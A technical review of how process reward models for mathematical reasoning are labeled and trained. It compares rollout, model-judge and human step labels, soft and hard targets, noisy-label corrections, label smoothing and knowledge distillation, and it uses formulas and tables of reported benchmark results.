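*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", on the grounds that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. Under this definition, the label is meant to depend on the model, and a soft target of 0.75 for the baker's first step is not an error. But the paper also says that the definition introduces noise, and it checks its labels against human judgments of the steps. Both make sense only if step correctness is the real goal and potential is a substitute for it.

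The case for predicting success is strongest in search, where a program repeatedly chooses which partial solution to extend. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the program should choose by how likely a partial solution is to reach the right final answer, rather than by whether its steps so far are correct. In their Game of 24 example, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1 are both correct, so even a perfect measure of correctness would rate them equally, but only the second can still lead to 24.

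Yu and colleagues also show that learning a success probability doesn't require separate rollouts from every step. They let a model write complete solutions and give every partial solution the label of its final answer, 1 or 0, so each solution serves as a single rollout from each of its steps. The reward model learns the mean of these labels, which estimates the chance that the model that wrote the solutions will finish correctly from there. With this reward model guiding the search, their system solved 78.7% of Game of 24 problems. The same generator solved 11% when it always took its most likely next token and 11.7% with majority voting over 100 solutions. This shows that predicting success probabilities is useful for search, but not that it is better than predicting step correctness, which neither baseline did.

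Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that choosing the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and that value models are particularly well suited to search. But they object to using value labels to train a model that is supposed to detect errors.

*MM-PRM* gives a different defense, namely that the share of successful rollouts carries information about the difficulty of the problem, how critical the step is and how uncertain the policy is. Whether this information helps depends on how the score is used. In Best-of-N, all candidates answer the same problem, so any effect of difficulty that they share cannot change which one is selected. An error detector with a fixed cutoff applies it to steps from different problems, so the same effect makes it reject valid steps in hard problems. Information about which steps are critical can help in both uses. *MM-PRM*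 also describes its model's output as the likelihood that the preceding step is logically correct, but a score that includes difficulty is not that likelihood.

Papers use the name "process reward model" for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the probability of success from that step. Two models with that name can therefore give the same step very different scores, and both scores can be accurate. Gadetsky and colleagues use the name for step correctness and say that rollout labels only complement labels of actual correctness.

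### Hard targets depend on the labeling model too

Zhang and colleagues use the argument against soft targets, but its first two premises apply equally to any label computed from rollouts. Ding and colleagues apply it to hard targets. They train with the any-success rule and write that the resulting PRM estimates only the labeling model's potential to reach the answer.

Applying a threshold changes which steps' labels depend most on the labeling model's ability. If a strong labeling model succeeds from a valid step 95% of the time and a weak one 50%, their soft targets average 0.95 and 0.5. Their any-success labels average 1.000 and 0.996, so the difference shrinks from 0.45 to 0.004. If the strong model repairs a wrong step 30% of the time and the weak one 2%, their soft targets average 0.3 and 0.02. Their any-success labels average 0.942 and 0.149, so the difference grows from 0.28 to 0.793.

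The any-success rule thus protects valid steps from the labeling model's mistakes, as long as the model isn't too weak, but it makes the labels of wrong steps depend more on the model's ability to repair errors. Which effect matters more depends on how often the model fails from valid steps and how often it repairs wrong ones. The claim that correctness is binary doesn't settle this, because a binary label can still record whether the model reached the right answer instead of whether the step was correct.

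### Comparing labels from rollouts, judges and people

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters by training three PRMs of 7 billion parameters each. The first two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, but one used labels from rollouts by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and the other used labels from a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as a judge. The third learned from about 264,000 samples of the human-labeled PRM800K. The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores, with accuracy on flawless solutions in brackets.

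| ProcessBench subset | Rollouts | Model judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 74.0 (91.2) | 60.9 (99.0) | 68.2 (95.3) |
| MATH (competition) | 47.3 (71.9) | 49.5 (94.8) | 62.6 (90.1) |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 (41.3) | 39.4 (97.1) | 50.7 (87.3) |
| Omni-MATH | 19.8 (54.4) | 36.1 (95.4) | 44.3 (86.3) |
| Average F1 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 56.5 |

The rollout-trained PRM did best on grade-school problems and far worse than the others on Olympiad problems. It accepted 91.2% of the flawless grade-school solutions but only 41.3% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. We would expect this drop if it had learned to give low scores to valid steps in problems the labeling model seldom solves. The judge-trained PRM, which was trained on the same solutions as the rollout-trained one, accepted 97.1% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions.

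Another result complicates that explanation. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the public *Math-Shepherd* data, also labeled by rollout, it accepted at least 93.8% of flawless solutions in every subset but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Rollout labels can therefore produce either a PRM that rejects too much or one that accepts too much. The two datasets differ in their problems, solutions and labeling models, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

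The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because both labeled the same problems and solutions, while the human-labeled data used different ones. This comparison supports the view that rollouts are a poor substitute for judgments of correctness on hard problems. It doesn't isolate the difference between predicting success and judging validity, because the judge was also a different model, with 72 billion parameters.

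Zhang and colleagues used the any-success rule for the rollout labels in this experiment, so the PRM that averaged 40.1 was trained on hard targets. The result is therefore evidence about rollouts as a source of labels and doesn't count against soft targets in particular. They compared soft and hard targets in a separate experiment.

The order reversed on Best-of-8. The rollout-trained PRM averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, the judge-trained PRM 65.3% and the human-trained PRM 64.9%. Best-of-8 checks only answers, so a reversal makes sense if the rollout-trained PRM had learned to predict right answers and the human-trained PRM to detect wrong steps. But the three averages span only one percentage point, and all are below the 66.2% from majority voting, so this is weak evidence that rollout labels are better for choosing answers.

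### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested how many of these errors various PRMs could locate, but they report the average of the four subsets, which gives the 7 solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Converting their percentages back into counts shows that the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located 19 of the 521 errors, about 4%, and the one trained on human labels located 174, or 33%. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

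Rollout labels should produce a low rate, since the final steps of these solutions have a success probability of 1 and many earlier steps may also have high probabilities. But human labels didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to keep only solutions for which rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained on the filtered data located 290 errors, or 56%. It also had far more training data than the human-labeled PRM, so its lead doesn't show that filtered labels are better than human ones.

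If a solution reaches the correct answer through flawed steps, a PRM that correctly gives it a low score may lose accuracy in Best-of-N by choosing another candidate with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found by manual annotation that their policy's correct solutions used flawed steps more often on harder problems, so the conflict between judging steps correctly and choosing correct answers grows with difficulty.

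### Which step score should count for the whole solution?

Multiplying step scores makes sense when they are probabilities of correctness, but not when they are success probabilities. A flawless solution to a hard problem might have success probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1 after its four steps. Their product is 0.036 and their minimum is 0.1, although the answer is right. The last value takes the whole solution into account, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it alone for rollout-trained PRMs. They report that it clearly beat the product and the minimum for these models, but that both did better than the last value for PRMs trained on judge or human labels.

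Their detailed Best-of-8 results support this only in part. The table shows average accuracy with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| PRM | Source of labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* data | Rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
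| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge, filtered | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last score was best for only one of the four PRMs trained purely on rollouts. For that PRM, the advantage disappeared with solutions from the 72-billion-parameter policy, where the three methods scored 69.3, 69.5 and 69.4. The theoretical reason for preferring the last score is sound if the success probabilities are accurate, but a trained PRM's final score may be too noisy to rely on alone.

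Zhang and colleagues also found that several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. A model of success probability should do this whenever the answer is wrong, because $p$ is 0 at the final step and cannot be lower at any earlier step. The PRM trained on filtered labels did this much less often, and it lost 1.5 points when the last step's score was used instead of the product of all step scores. Both results suggest that requiring agreement with a judge made its scores less a prediction of success and more a judgment of the steps.

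## What the theory of learning from noisy labels says

If a reward model is meant to learn whether steps are correct, some of its rollout labels are wrong. Researchers were studying how to train on partly wrong labels before reward models existed, mostly with images, whose labels often come from search engines or untrained workers. They know a good deal about how much error a classifier tolerates and how to correct for it. Most of these results assume that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the individual example, but for rollouts it does.

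### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is symmetric if every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the true answer, as when a program flips 10% of step labels at random. Noise is class-dependent if the chance depends only on the true answer, for example if a labeling method rejects 40% of valid steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones in every kind of problem. Noise is instance-dependent if the chance also varies with the example, as when a labeling model rejects 5% of valid steps in grade-school problems and 95% in Olympiad problems.

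In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) gave the first general guarantees for class-dependent noise with the loss functions used in practice. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) wrote that little was known about instance-dependent noise.

### How flip rates move the average label

Let $\eta$ be the probability that a step is valid, given what the reward model can tell about it. Let $a$ be the false-negative rate, the chance that a valid step gets the label 0, and $b$ the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong step gets the label 1. A label of 1 comes either from a valid step that escaped a flip or from a wrong step that suffered one, so the mean label is

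$$m = \eta(1-a) + (1-\eta)\,b = (1-a-b)\,\eta + b.$$

A reward model trained with cross-entropy learns $m$. Its scores run from $b$ to $1-a$ instead of from 0 to 1. As long as $a+b<1$, a step that is more likely to be valid still gets a higher score, so the ranking survives. A cutoff of 0.5 may not, because $m$ exceeds one half only when

$$\eta > \frac{1/2-b}{1-a-b}.$$

With symmetric noise the right-hand side is one half, so a cutoff of one half stays correct at any flip rate below 50%. Unequal flip rates move the correct cutoff away from one half. The table shows the effect on steps that are clearly valid ($\eta=1$) or clearly wrong ($\eta=0$).

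| False-negative rate $a$ | False-positive rate $b$ | Mean label, valid step | Mean label, wrong step | Does 0.5 separate them? | Corrected cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | No, it rejects both | 0.225 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | No, it accepts both | 0.775 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | No, the order is reversed | none |

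In the third row, the reward model separates valid from wrong steps perfectly, but an error detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every step. Moving the cutoff to $(1-a+b)/2$, the value of $m$ at $\eta=1/2$, fixes this. Natarajan and colleagues prove that when the two kinds of mistake are weighted to match this cutoff, the best classifier on noisy labels is the same as the best classifier on clean labels with unweighted mistakes.

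For a less certain step, the reward model's score passes 0.5 only if the step is at least 82% likely to be valid. The second row doesn't show this problem because it contains only clear cases.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan and colleagues also show how to repair the scores themselves. They change the loss so that its average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this amounts to replacing each noisy label $\tilde y$ with

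$$\frac{\tilde y - b}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.05$, a label of 1 becomes a target of 1.73 and a label of 0 becomes a target of −0.09. A valid step gets 1.73 with probability 0.6 and −0.09 with probability 0.4, so its average target is 1. A wrong step gets them with probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, so its average target is 0.

Patrini and colleagues extended this method to many classes and called it backward correction. Its weakness is that the targets lie outside the range of a probability. With a target of 1.73, the loss falls without limit as the score approaches 1. *SIGUA* (2018) notes that flexible networks drive the loss down this way and overfit.

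Their alternative, forward correction, leaves the labels alone and adjusts the prediction for the noise. The program computes $(1-a-b)\,r+b$ from the score $r$ and compares the result with the noisy label. For a valid step with a mean label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when $0.55\,r+0.05=0.6$, which gives $r=1$. After training, one uses $r$ directly.

Both corrections need the flip rates $a$ and $b$. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, since people must either assume the rates or estimate them from clean labels, from several noisy labels per example, or with further assumptions. Patrini and colleagues estimate them with further assumptions. They first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. Next, they find an example that the network assigns to a class with very high confidence, assume that the example certainly belongs to that class, and take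 the flip rates from the network's probabilities for all classes on that example. They then retrain with the correction. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the same first step as part of backward correction.

The accuracy of the estimated rates matters a great deal. The table gives forward correction's test accuracy, in percent, at the highest noise level Patrini and colleagues tried on each dataset.

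| Dataset and network | No added noise | Noise, no correction | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, word embeddings | 86.7 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| IMDB film reviews, recurrent network | 87.8 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 14 layers | 87.8 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

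The film reviews are the most similar to step labels because they have two classes with unequal flip rates, 5% in one direction and 40% in the other, as in the second row of the earlier table. Correcting with the known flip rates recovered most of the lost accuracy on every dataset. Correcting with estimated rates worked nearly as well for one of the two networks trained on the reviews, but on CIFAR-100 it did worse than no correction.

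### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves every hard label toward the middle by the same amount. For two classes and a smoothing rate $r$, the new target is

$$y' = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{2},$$

so with $r=0.2$ a label of 1 becomes 0.9 and a label of 0 becomes 0.1. These targets look like shares of successful rollouts, but every step labeled 1 gets the same 0.9, so they carry no information about how good the individual step is.

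In theory, label smoothing should make label noise worse. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) points out that smoothing has the same effect on the average label as injecting symmetric noise. With two classes, a smoothing rate of 0.2 corresponds to flipping 10% of the labels at random. Backward correction does the opposite of smoothing by moving the targets further apart.

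Smoothing still helped in their experiments, where they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones on three image datasets. On ImageNet, smoothing raised test accuracy from 70.86% to as much as 71.55%, while forward correction reached 73.35%. On the CIFAR-100 training images with corrupted labels, raising the smoothing rate from 0 to 0.2 increased the share for which the network gave the true class from 39.9% to 53.0%, and reduced the share for which it repeated the false label from 17.9% to 8.3%.

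Lukasik and colleagues explain this as regularization, in which smoothing discourages the network from fitting any single label too closely, including the false ones. This is compatible with the argument about averages, because a network with limited data can memorize individual errors, and smoothing reduces the memorizing even though it moves the average label further from the truth. However, the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.111 without smoothing to 0.156 with smoothing at a rate of 0.2. At the same setting, it rose to 0.165 with forward correction and 0.266 with backward correction.

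Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, replied that the benefit disappears when there is a lot of noise. They allow $r$ to be negative, which pushes the targets apart. If clean data would need no smoothing, the best rate for two classes with a symmetric flip rate $e$ is

$$r = \frac{-2e}{1-2e}.$$

At $e=0.3$ this gives −1.5, which turns a label of 1 into 1.75 and a label of 0 into −0.75. Backward correction gives the same two numbers, and Wei and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for symmetric noise.

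Their results on Splice, a small dataset of DNA sequences, agree with the formula in direction. With clean labels, accuracy was 98.0% at a smoothing rate of 0.8 and 94.3% at −8. With 40% of the labels flipped, the same rates gave 76.0% and 84.5%. Results on larger image datasets were less regular. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the best positive and best negative rates both gave 88.9%, against 85.1% without smoothing. With 60% noise, the best positive rate gave 74.2%, no smoothing 75.3% and the best negative rate 77.4%. But a negative rate also did best on clean CIFAR-10 labels, so denoising can't be the only reason it helps.

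These experiments are weak evidence about rollout shares, which differ from step to step. But they show that targets between 0 and 1 can help a classifier even when the fractions carry no information, so a gain from soft targets doesn't prove that the reward model used the information in them.

### Comparing soft and hard labels under noise

De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, tested informative soft labels in two ways. One was a simulation in which they drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds and tried to recover the center of one cloud. Hard labels recorded which cloud each point came from, while soft labels gave the exact probability that a point at that position came from each cloud. They used sample sizes from 4 to 10,000 and repeated each setting 100,000 times.

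Exact soft labels gave better estimates at every sample size, and the advantage was largest in small samples. The two researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. The noisy soft labels still gave better estimates in small samples, but the clean hard labels did better in large ones. The researchers explain that many hard labels convey the same information as a few soft ones.

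That explains why hard labels catch up with soft labels, but not why they overtake them. Hard labels probably overtake because the program clipped the noisy soft labels to the range 0 to 1. This raises the average label of a point with a true probability of 0 to 0.04. A larger sample averages out the random part of the noise but doesn't remove this shift, which clean hard labels don't have.

The second test used 17 real datasets with artificial labels. De Vries and Thierens trained a model on each dataset, treated its predictions as the truth, and hid some of the input features so that the rest no longer determined the answer. They then added six kinds of noise to the resulting soft labels. Two were random, and four imitated people who state probabilities that are too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate. They made the hard labels by taking the more probable class from the noisy soft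 labels, so both kinds of label contained the same errors.

Without noise, the best soft-label method, which combined many classifiers, ranked examples significantly better than its hard-label counterpart with three of the four types of classifier and about equally well with the fourth. Soft labels also ranked examples better under all four kinds of human miscalibration. Under random noise, they still did better if the labels were originally quite uncertain, but if the labels were originally mostly certain, hard labels did as well or slightly better once the noise was strong.

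This comparison is relevant to rollout shares thresholded at one half, because this threshold also keeps the more probable class. It is less relevant to the any-success rule, which can keep the less probable class.

Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared soft and hard labels that a network assigns to its own training data. They replaced 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random classes and first trained a network on these labels. They then alternated between replacing the labels with the network's predictions and training it further. This procedure is related to self-distillation. Soft labels stored the predicted probabilities, while hard labels stored only the most probable class. A fresh network trained on the final labels reached 86.0% test accuracy with soft labels and 85.7% with the best hard version.

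That difference is 30 images out of 10,000, too few to settle much. Another result supports soft labels better. The most probable class was correct in 97.5% of the final soft labels with a top probability above 0.99, compared with 53.3% of those with a top probability below 0.9. Converting both groups to hard labels would remove this difference in certainty.

Tanaka and colleagues also report a failure that resembles the situation with rollouts. They labeled images by automatically grouping them by visual similarity, and 62.5% of the labels were correct. The network fitted these labels more easily than labels with 30% random replacements, although more of the similarity-based labels were wrong, and the relabeling procedure corrected them poorly. A network is slow to learn random errors because they form no pattern, but it can learn errors that follow from the content of the image just as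 it learns other patterns in the data.

In *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2025) study theoretically what makes a soft label good. They build soft labels by mixing a hard label with extra information, then measure the distance from the true class probabilities. One part of this distance depends on how well the soft label estimates the probability of the class that the hard label names, and the second part depends on how well the extra information divides the remaining probability among the other classes. They conclude that the essential information is about the other classes.

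Step labels reverse this conclusion because they have only two classes. The other class must receive all the remaining probability, so the first part is always zero, and the quality of a soft step label depends entirely on whether its number is right. Sugiyama and Uchida also derive a bound on the trained classifier's error. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples if the soft labels are close to the truth, but only with the fourth root if they are far from it. In the second case, halving that part of the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

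### Several noisy labels for one example

Eight rollouts from a step are like eight annotators labeling the same picture. We can train on the majority label or keep all eight labels. De Vries and Thierens report that Sheng and colleagues compared these options in 2008 and 2011 and found that keeping both classes, each weighted by its share of the votes, worked better than using the majority label.

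Voting produces cleaner labels when each annotator is right more often than not. If five independent annotators each have a 30% chance of error, their majority is wrong 16% of the time. But if the example is hard enough that each has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, and keeping only the majority label discards the split that would have shown the example was hard.

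Eight rollouts from one labeling model are like eight attempts by the same annotator, because they share the same weaknesses. If the model has a 0.3 probability of success from a valid step, a single rollout fails 70% of the time, and requiring 5 successes in 8 rollouts gives the wrong label 94% of the time.

De Vries and Thierens tried two other ways of simplifying soft labels. Drawing one hard label at random in proportion to the probabilities generally did worse than keeping both classes with weights, presumably because it adds sampling noise. On average, no method that discarded the least certain examples beat a plain majority-label baseline, and results tended to be better the fewer examples were discarded.

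### Rollout errors depend on the problem

The flip-rate formula applies to rollouts if each rollout is treated as one noisy label of step correctness. If the labeling model succeeds from valid steps with probability $p_v$ and from wrong steps with probability $p_w$, then valid steps are mislabeled at rate $a=1-p_v$ and wrong steps at rate $b=p_w$. The soft target has the same mean as a single rollout. With $K$ rollouts, the any-success rule lowers $a$ to $(1-p_v)^K$ but raises $b$ to $1-(1-p_w)^K$. The table shows the mean labels for three invented problems with 8 rollouts per step.

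| Problem | $p_v$ | $p_w$ | Soft target: valid, wrong | Any-success rule: valid, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.95, 0.40 | 1.000, 0.983 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.996, 0.337 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05, 0.005 | 0.337, 0.039 |

Within each problem, valid steps get higher labels than wrong ones, so a suitable cutoff would separate them, but no single cutoff works for all three problems. Under both targets, a wrong step in the easy problem gets a higher label than a valid step in the hard one. A valid step in the hard problem and a wrong step in the medium problem both have a success probability of 0.05, so any target computed from these rollouts treats them alike.

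Patrini and colleagues cite a more reassuring result, that even instance-dependent noise can leave the best possible classifier unchanged. The flip-rate formula shows that, for clearly valid and clearly wrong steps, a cutoff of 0.5 stays correct if the chance of a flip is below one half for every step. With soft targets, valid steps then need a success probability above 0.5 and wrong steps need one below 0.5. With the any-success rule and 8 rollouts, the dividing line is 0.083. The medium problem comfortably meets the any-success condition and sits exactly on the boundary of the soft-target condition. The easy problem meets only the soft-target condition, and the hard problem meets neither.

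Loss correction doesn't fix this if it uses one pair of rates for the whole dataset. Suppose half of the valid steps and half of the wrong ones come from the easy problem and the rest from the hard one. The average flip rates for soft targets are then $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2025$. Backward correction with these rates changes the mean label to 0.66 for the easy problem's wrong steps and to −0.51 for the hard problem's valid steps. The correction spreads the means apart but keeps their order, so the easy problem's wrong steps pass a cutoff of 0.5 and the hard problem's valid steps fail.

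Estimating the flip rates from confident examples would also fail. The valid steps with the highest scores come from problems the labeling model nearly always solves, and the steps with the lowest scores come from situations in which it nearly always fails. Both estimated rates would therefore be close to zero, and the labels would appear to need no correction. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) writes the correction with a separate set of flip rates for each example. That would work in principle, but it requires knowing how often the labeling model succeeds from valid and from wrong steps in each problem, which in turn requires knowing which steps are valid.

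The same difficulty affects evaluation on ProcessBench, where the cutoff for scalar PRMs comes from the easiest subset. If a PRM has learned success probabilities, this cutoff will tend to be too high for the harder subsets.

### Sampling variance and bias

*Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) describes binary labels as soft labels plus random noise. It recovers the soft label by averaging the binary labels of identical or similar examples. The proof assumes the noise has a mean of zero, so that errors in one direction cancel those in the other.

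Whether rollouts meet this assumption depends on what the label is meant to record. As a record of the success probability $p$, a rollout is too high when it succeeds and too low when it fails, and these errors cancel exactly on average. As a record of step correctness, a rollout from a valid step can only be right or too low, so nothing cancels. Let $c$ be 1 for a valid step and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared error of the soft target is then

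$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S/K-c)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{K} + (p-c)^2,$$

where $S$ is again the number of successes. The first term is sampling variance, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The second is squared bias, which doesn't depend on $K$ at all.

More sampling helps least on hard problems, where the labels are worst. For a valid step with $p=0.7$, 8 rollouts give a variance of 0.026 and a squared bias of 0.09, and increasing to 64 rollouts reduces the total error by about 20%. For a valid step with $p=0.1$, 8 rollouts give a variance of 0.011 and a squared bias of 0.81, and increasing to 64 reduces the total error by about 1%.

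Sampling more rollouts does change the any-success rule's labels, but only by moving them toward 1 for nearly every step. When a valid step and a wrong step have the same $p$, the rule's error rates on the two always add up to 100%, so extra rollouts raise the error rate on the wrong step by as much as they lower it on the valid one.

Training on more steps has the same limit as adding rollouts, because both average out random errors in individual labels. The rollout-trained PRM of Zhang and colleagues learned from 860,000 solutions, so sampling variance is unlikely to explain why it rejected so many flawless OlympiadBench solutions. The bias against hard problems that Ding and colleagues found is a more likely reason.

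## Soft targets in knowledge distillation and labels from model judges

Noisy-label theory treats a training label as a corrupted version of the true label. Researchers in knowledge distillation instead study when a trained model's labels are more useful than the original ones. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities predicted by a teacher model, which is usually larger. A language model that judges solution steps to train a reward model is a teacher in this sense, while the labeling model that finishes solutions is only partly one.

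### Distillation and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form. A classifier computes a logit $z_i$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities through

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. With two classes only the difference $z$ between the logits matters, and the formula becomes $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$. A step with $z=4$ gets 0.98 at $T=1$, 0.88 at $T=2$ and 0.73 at $T=4$. As $T$ falls toward 0, the probability goes to exactly 0 or 1, so a hard target cut at one half is the low-temperature limit of a soft one.

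The student trains at the teacher's high temperature and returns to $T=1$ afterward. A student that matches the teacher perfectly therefore ends up with the teacher's original 0.98. The temperature changes how strongly training corrects each mismatch along the way. If $v$ is the teacher's logit and $z$ the student's, the gradient at high temperature is approximately

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-v/T}}\right) \approx \frac{z-v}{4T^2}.$$

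At high temperature, an error of one logit gets about the same correction across the whole range of logits, which is not true at $T=1$. When the true labels are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss term for them, usually with a much lower weight. They multiply the soft-target term by $T^2$ to keep the two terms in proportion when $T$ changes.

On handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller student network trained on ordinary labels without regularization made 146. Adding the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20 reduced the student's errors to 74. In another run, the student's training data contained no 3s. With its bias toward that class raised, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

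Step labels have only two classes, so they cannot carry that kind of information. Soft step labels need a different justification.

A speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues does not isolate the benefit of using probabilities as targets. With 3% of the training data, a model trained on hard targets reached 44.5% accuracy and one trained on soft targets reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% from hard targets on all the data. But the teacher that produced the soft targets had seen all the data, so its targets also carried information from the missing 97%. Hinton and colleagues did not train a student on the same teacher's predictions converted to hard labels, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the probabilities.

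### Lower variance at the price of bias

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains the benefit of soft targets without relying on similarity between classes. It starts from an ideal teacher that outputs the true probability of each label given the input. For steps, this is $\eta$, the probability that a step is valid.

Suppose that 80% of the steps in a group of look-alikes are valid and the reward model scores them all at 0.8. The cross-entropy loss is 0.22 on a label of 1 and 1.61 on a label of 0. It averages 0.50, but from step to step it varies with a standard deviation of 0.55. With the soft target 0.8, the loss is 0.50 every time. In general, the two losses differ by the logit $z$ of the score, so random hard labels add

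$$\eta(1-\eta)\,z^2$$

to the variance of the loss on a step. This extra variance vanishes if the label is certain or if the score is exactly one half. Menon and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes, and show that the lower variance gives a tighter bound on the student's error on new data.

A real teacher's probabilities are only estimates. The table gives the expected squared error of the score a student learns for the group from $N$ of these steps.

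| Labels on the $N$ steps | $N=4$ | $N=16$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 0 or 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0016 |
| Exact teacher, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher that is too low, 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Verdict of either teacher, 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The teacher that outputs 0.7 is more accurate than an estimate from true labels when the student has fewer than 16 of them, and less accurate when it has more. Rounding the output to a hard label of 1 makes even the exact teacher, which outputs 0.8, no better than four true labels. The rounding does no harm if only the decision at a cutoff of 0.5 matters, because 0.7, 0.8 and 1 are all above it.

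Menon and colleagues' bound for imperfect teachers has the same two parts. One is the variance of the loss under the teacher's targets, divided by $N$. The other depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and more student data does not reduce it. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) likewise bounds the student's error by the teacher's mean squared error against the true probabilities.

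A good teacher in this sense need not be the most accurate one. In a simulation, Menon and colleagues distorted an ideal teacher's probabilities without changing its hard labels. Their most extreme settings turned 0.8 into 0.97 or 0.51. Students trained on the undistorted probabilities were the most accurate. On CIFAR-100 photographs, deeper teacher networks were more accurate, but their probabilities got worse beyond a depth of 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. Softening a deeper teacher's probabilities with a higher temperature can partly correct them. For a 32-layer teacher, a temperature of 2 gave the best probabilities and a temperature of 3 gave the best student.

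*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews a result that when there are more training examples than parameters, the optimal teacher is the true model itself, and distillation cannot beat direct supervision on the real labels. This limit matters for reward models trained on a lot of data. With fewer examples than parameters, a well-chosen teacher does help. For step correctness, however, the real labels needed for direct supervision are missing.

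### What hardening does to the student

Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, compare hard and soft labels from the same source. They fit a proxy to a small labeled dataset, sometimes using extra information that the final model never sees. The proxy labels the remaining data, and the final model trains on all of it, including the original labeled set. The proxy's estimated probability can be thresholded at one half to give a hard label, or used to draw a "stochastic soft label" at random, which is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

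In the test case, the true label is 1 only if two events both occur. The proxy observes the first event, and the final model must predict the label without observing either. Suppose that for some input the events are independent and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, so the label is 1 with probability 0.54. An ideal proxy estimates 0.6 when the first event occurs and 0 otherwise. Labels sampled from these estimates average 0.54. Thresholding turns every 0.6 into 1, so hard labels average 0.9. If the second event had probability 0.4, the true probability would be 0.36 and every hard label would be 0.

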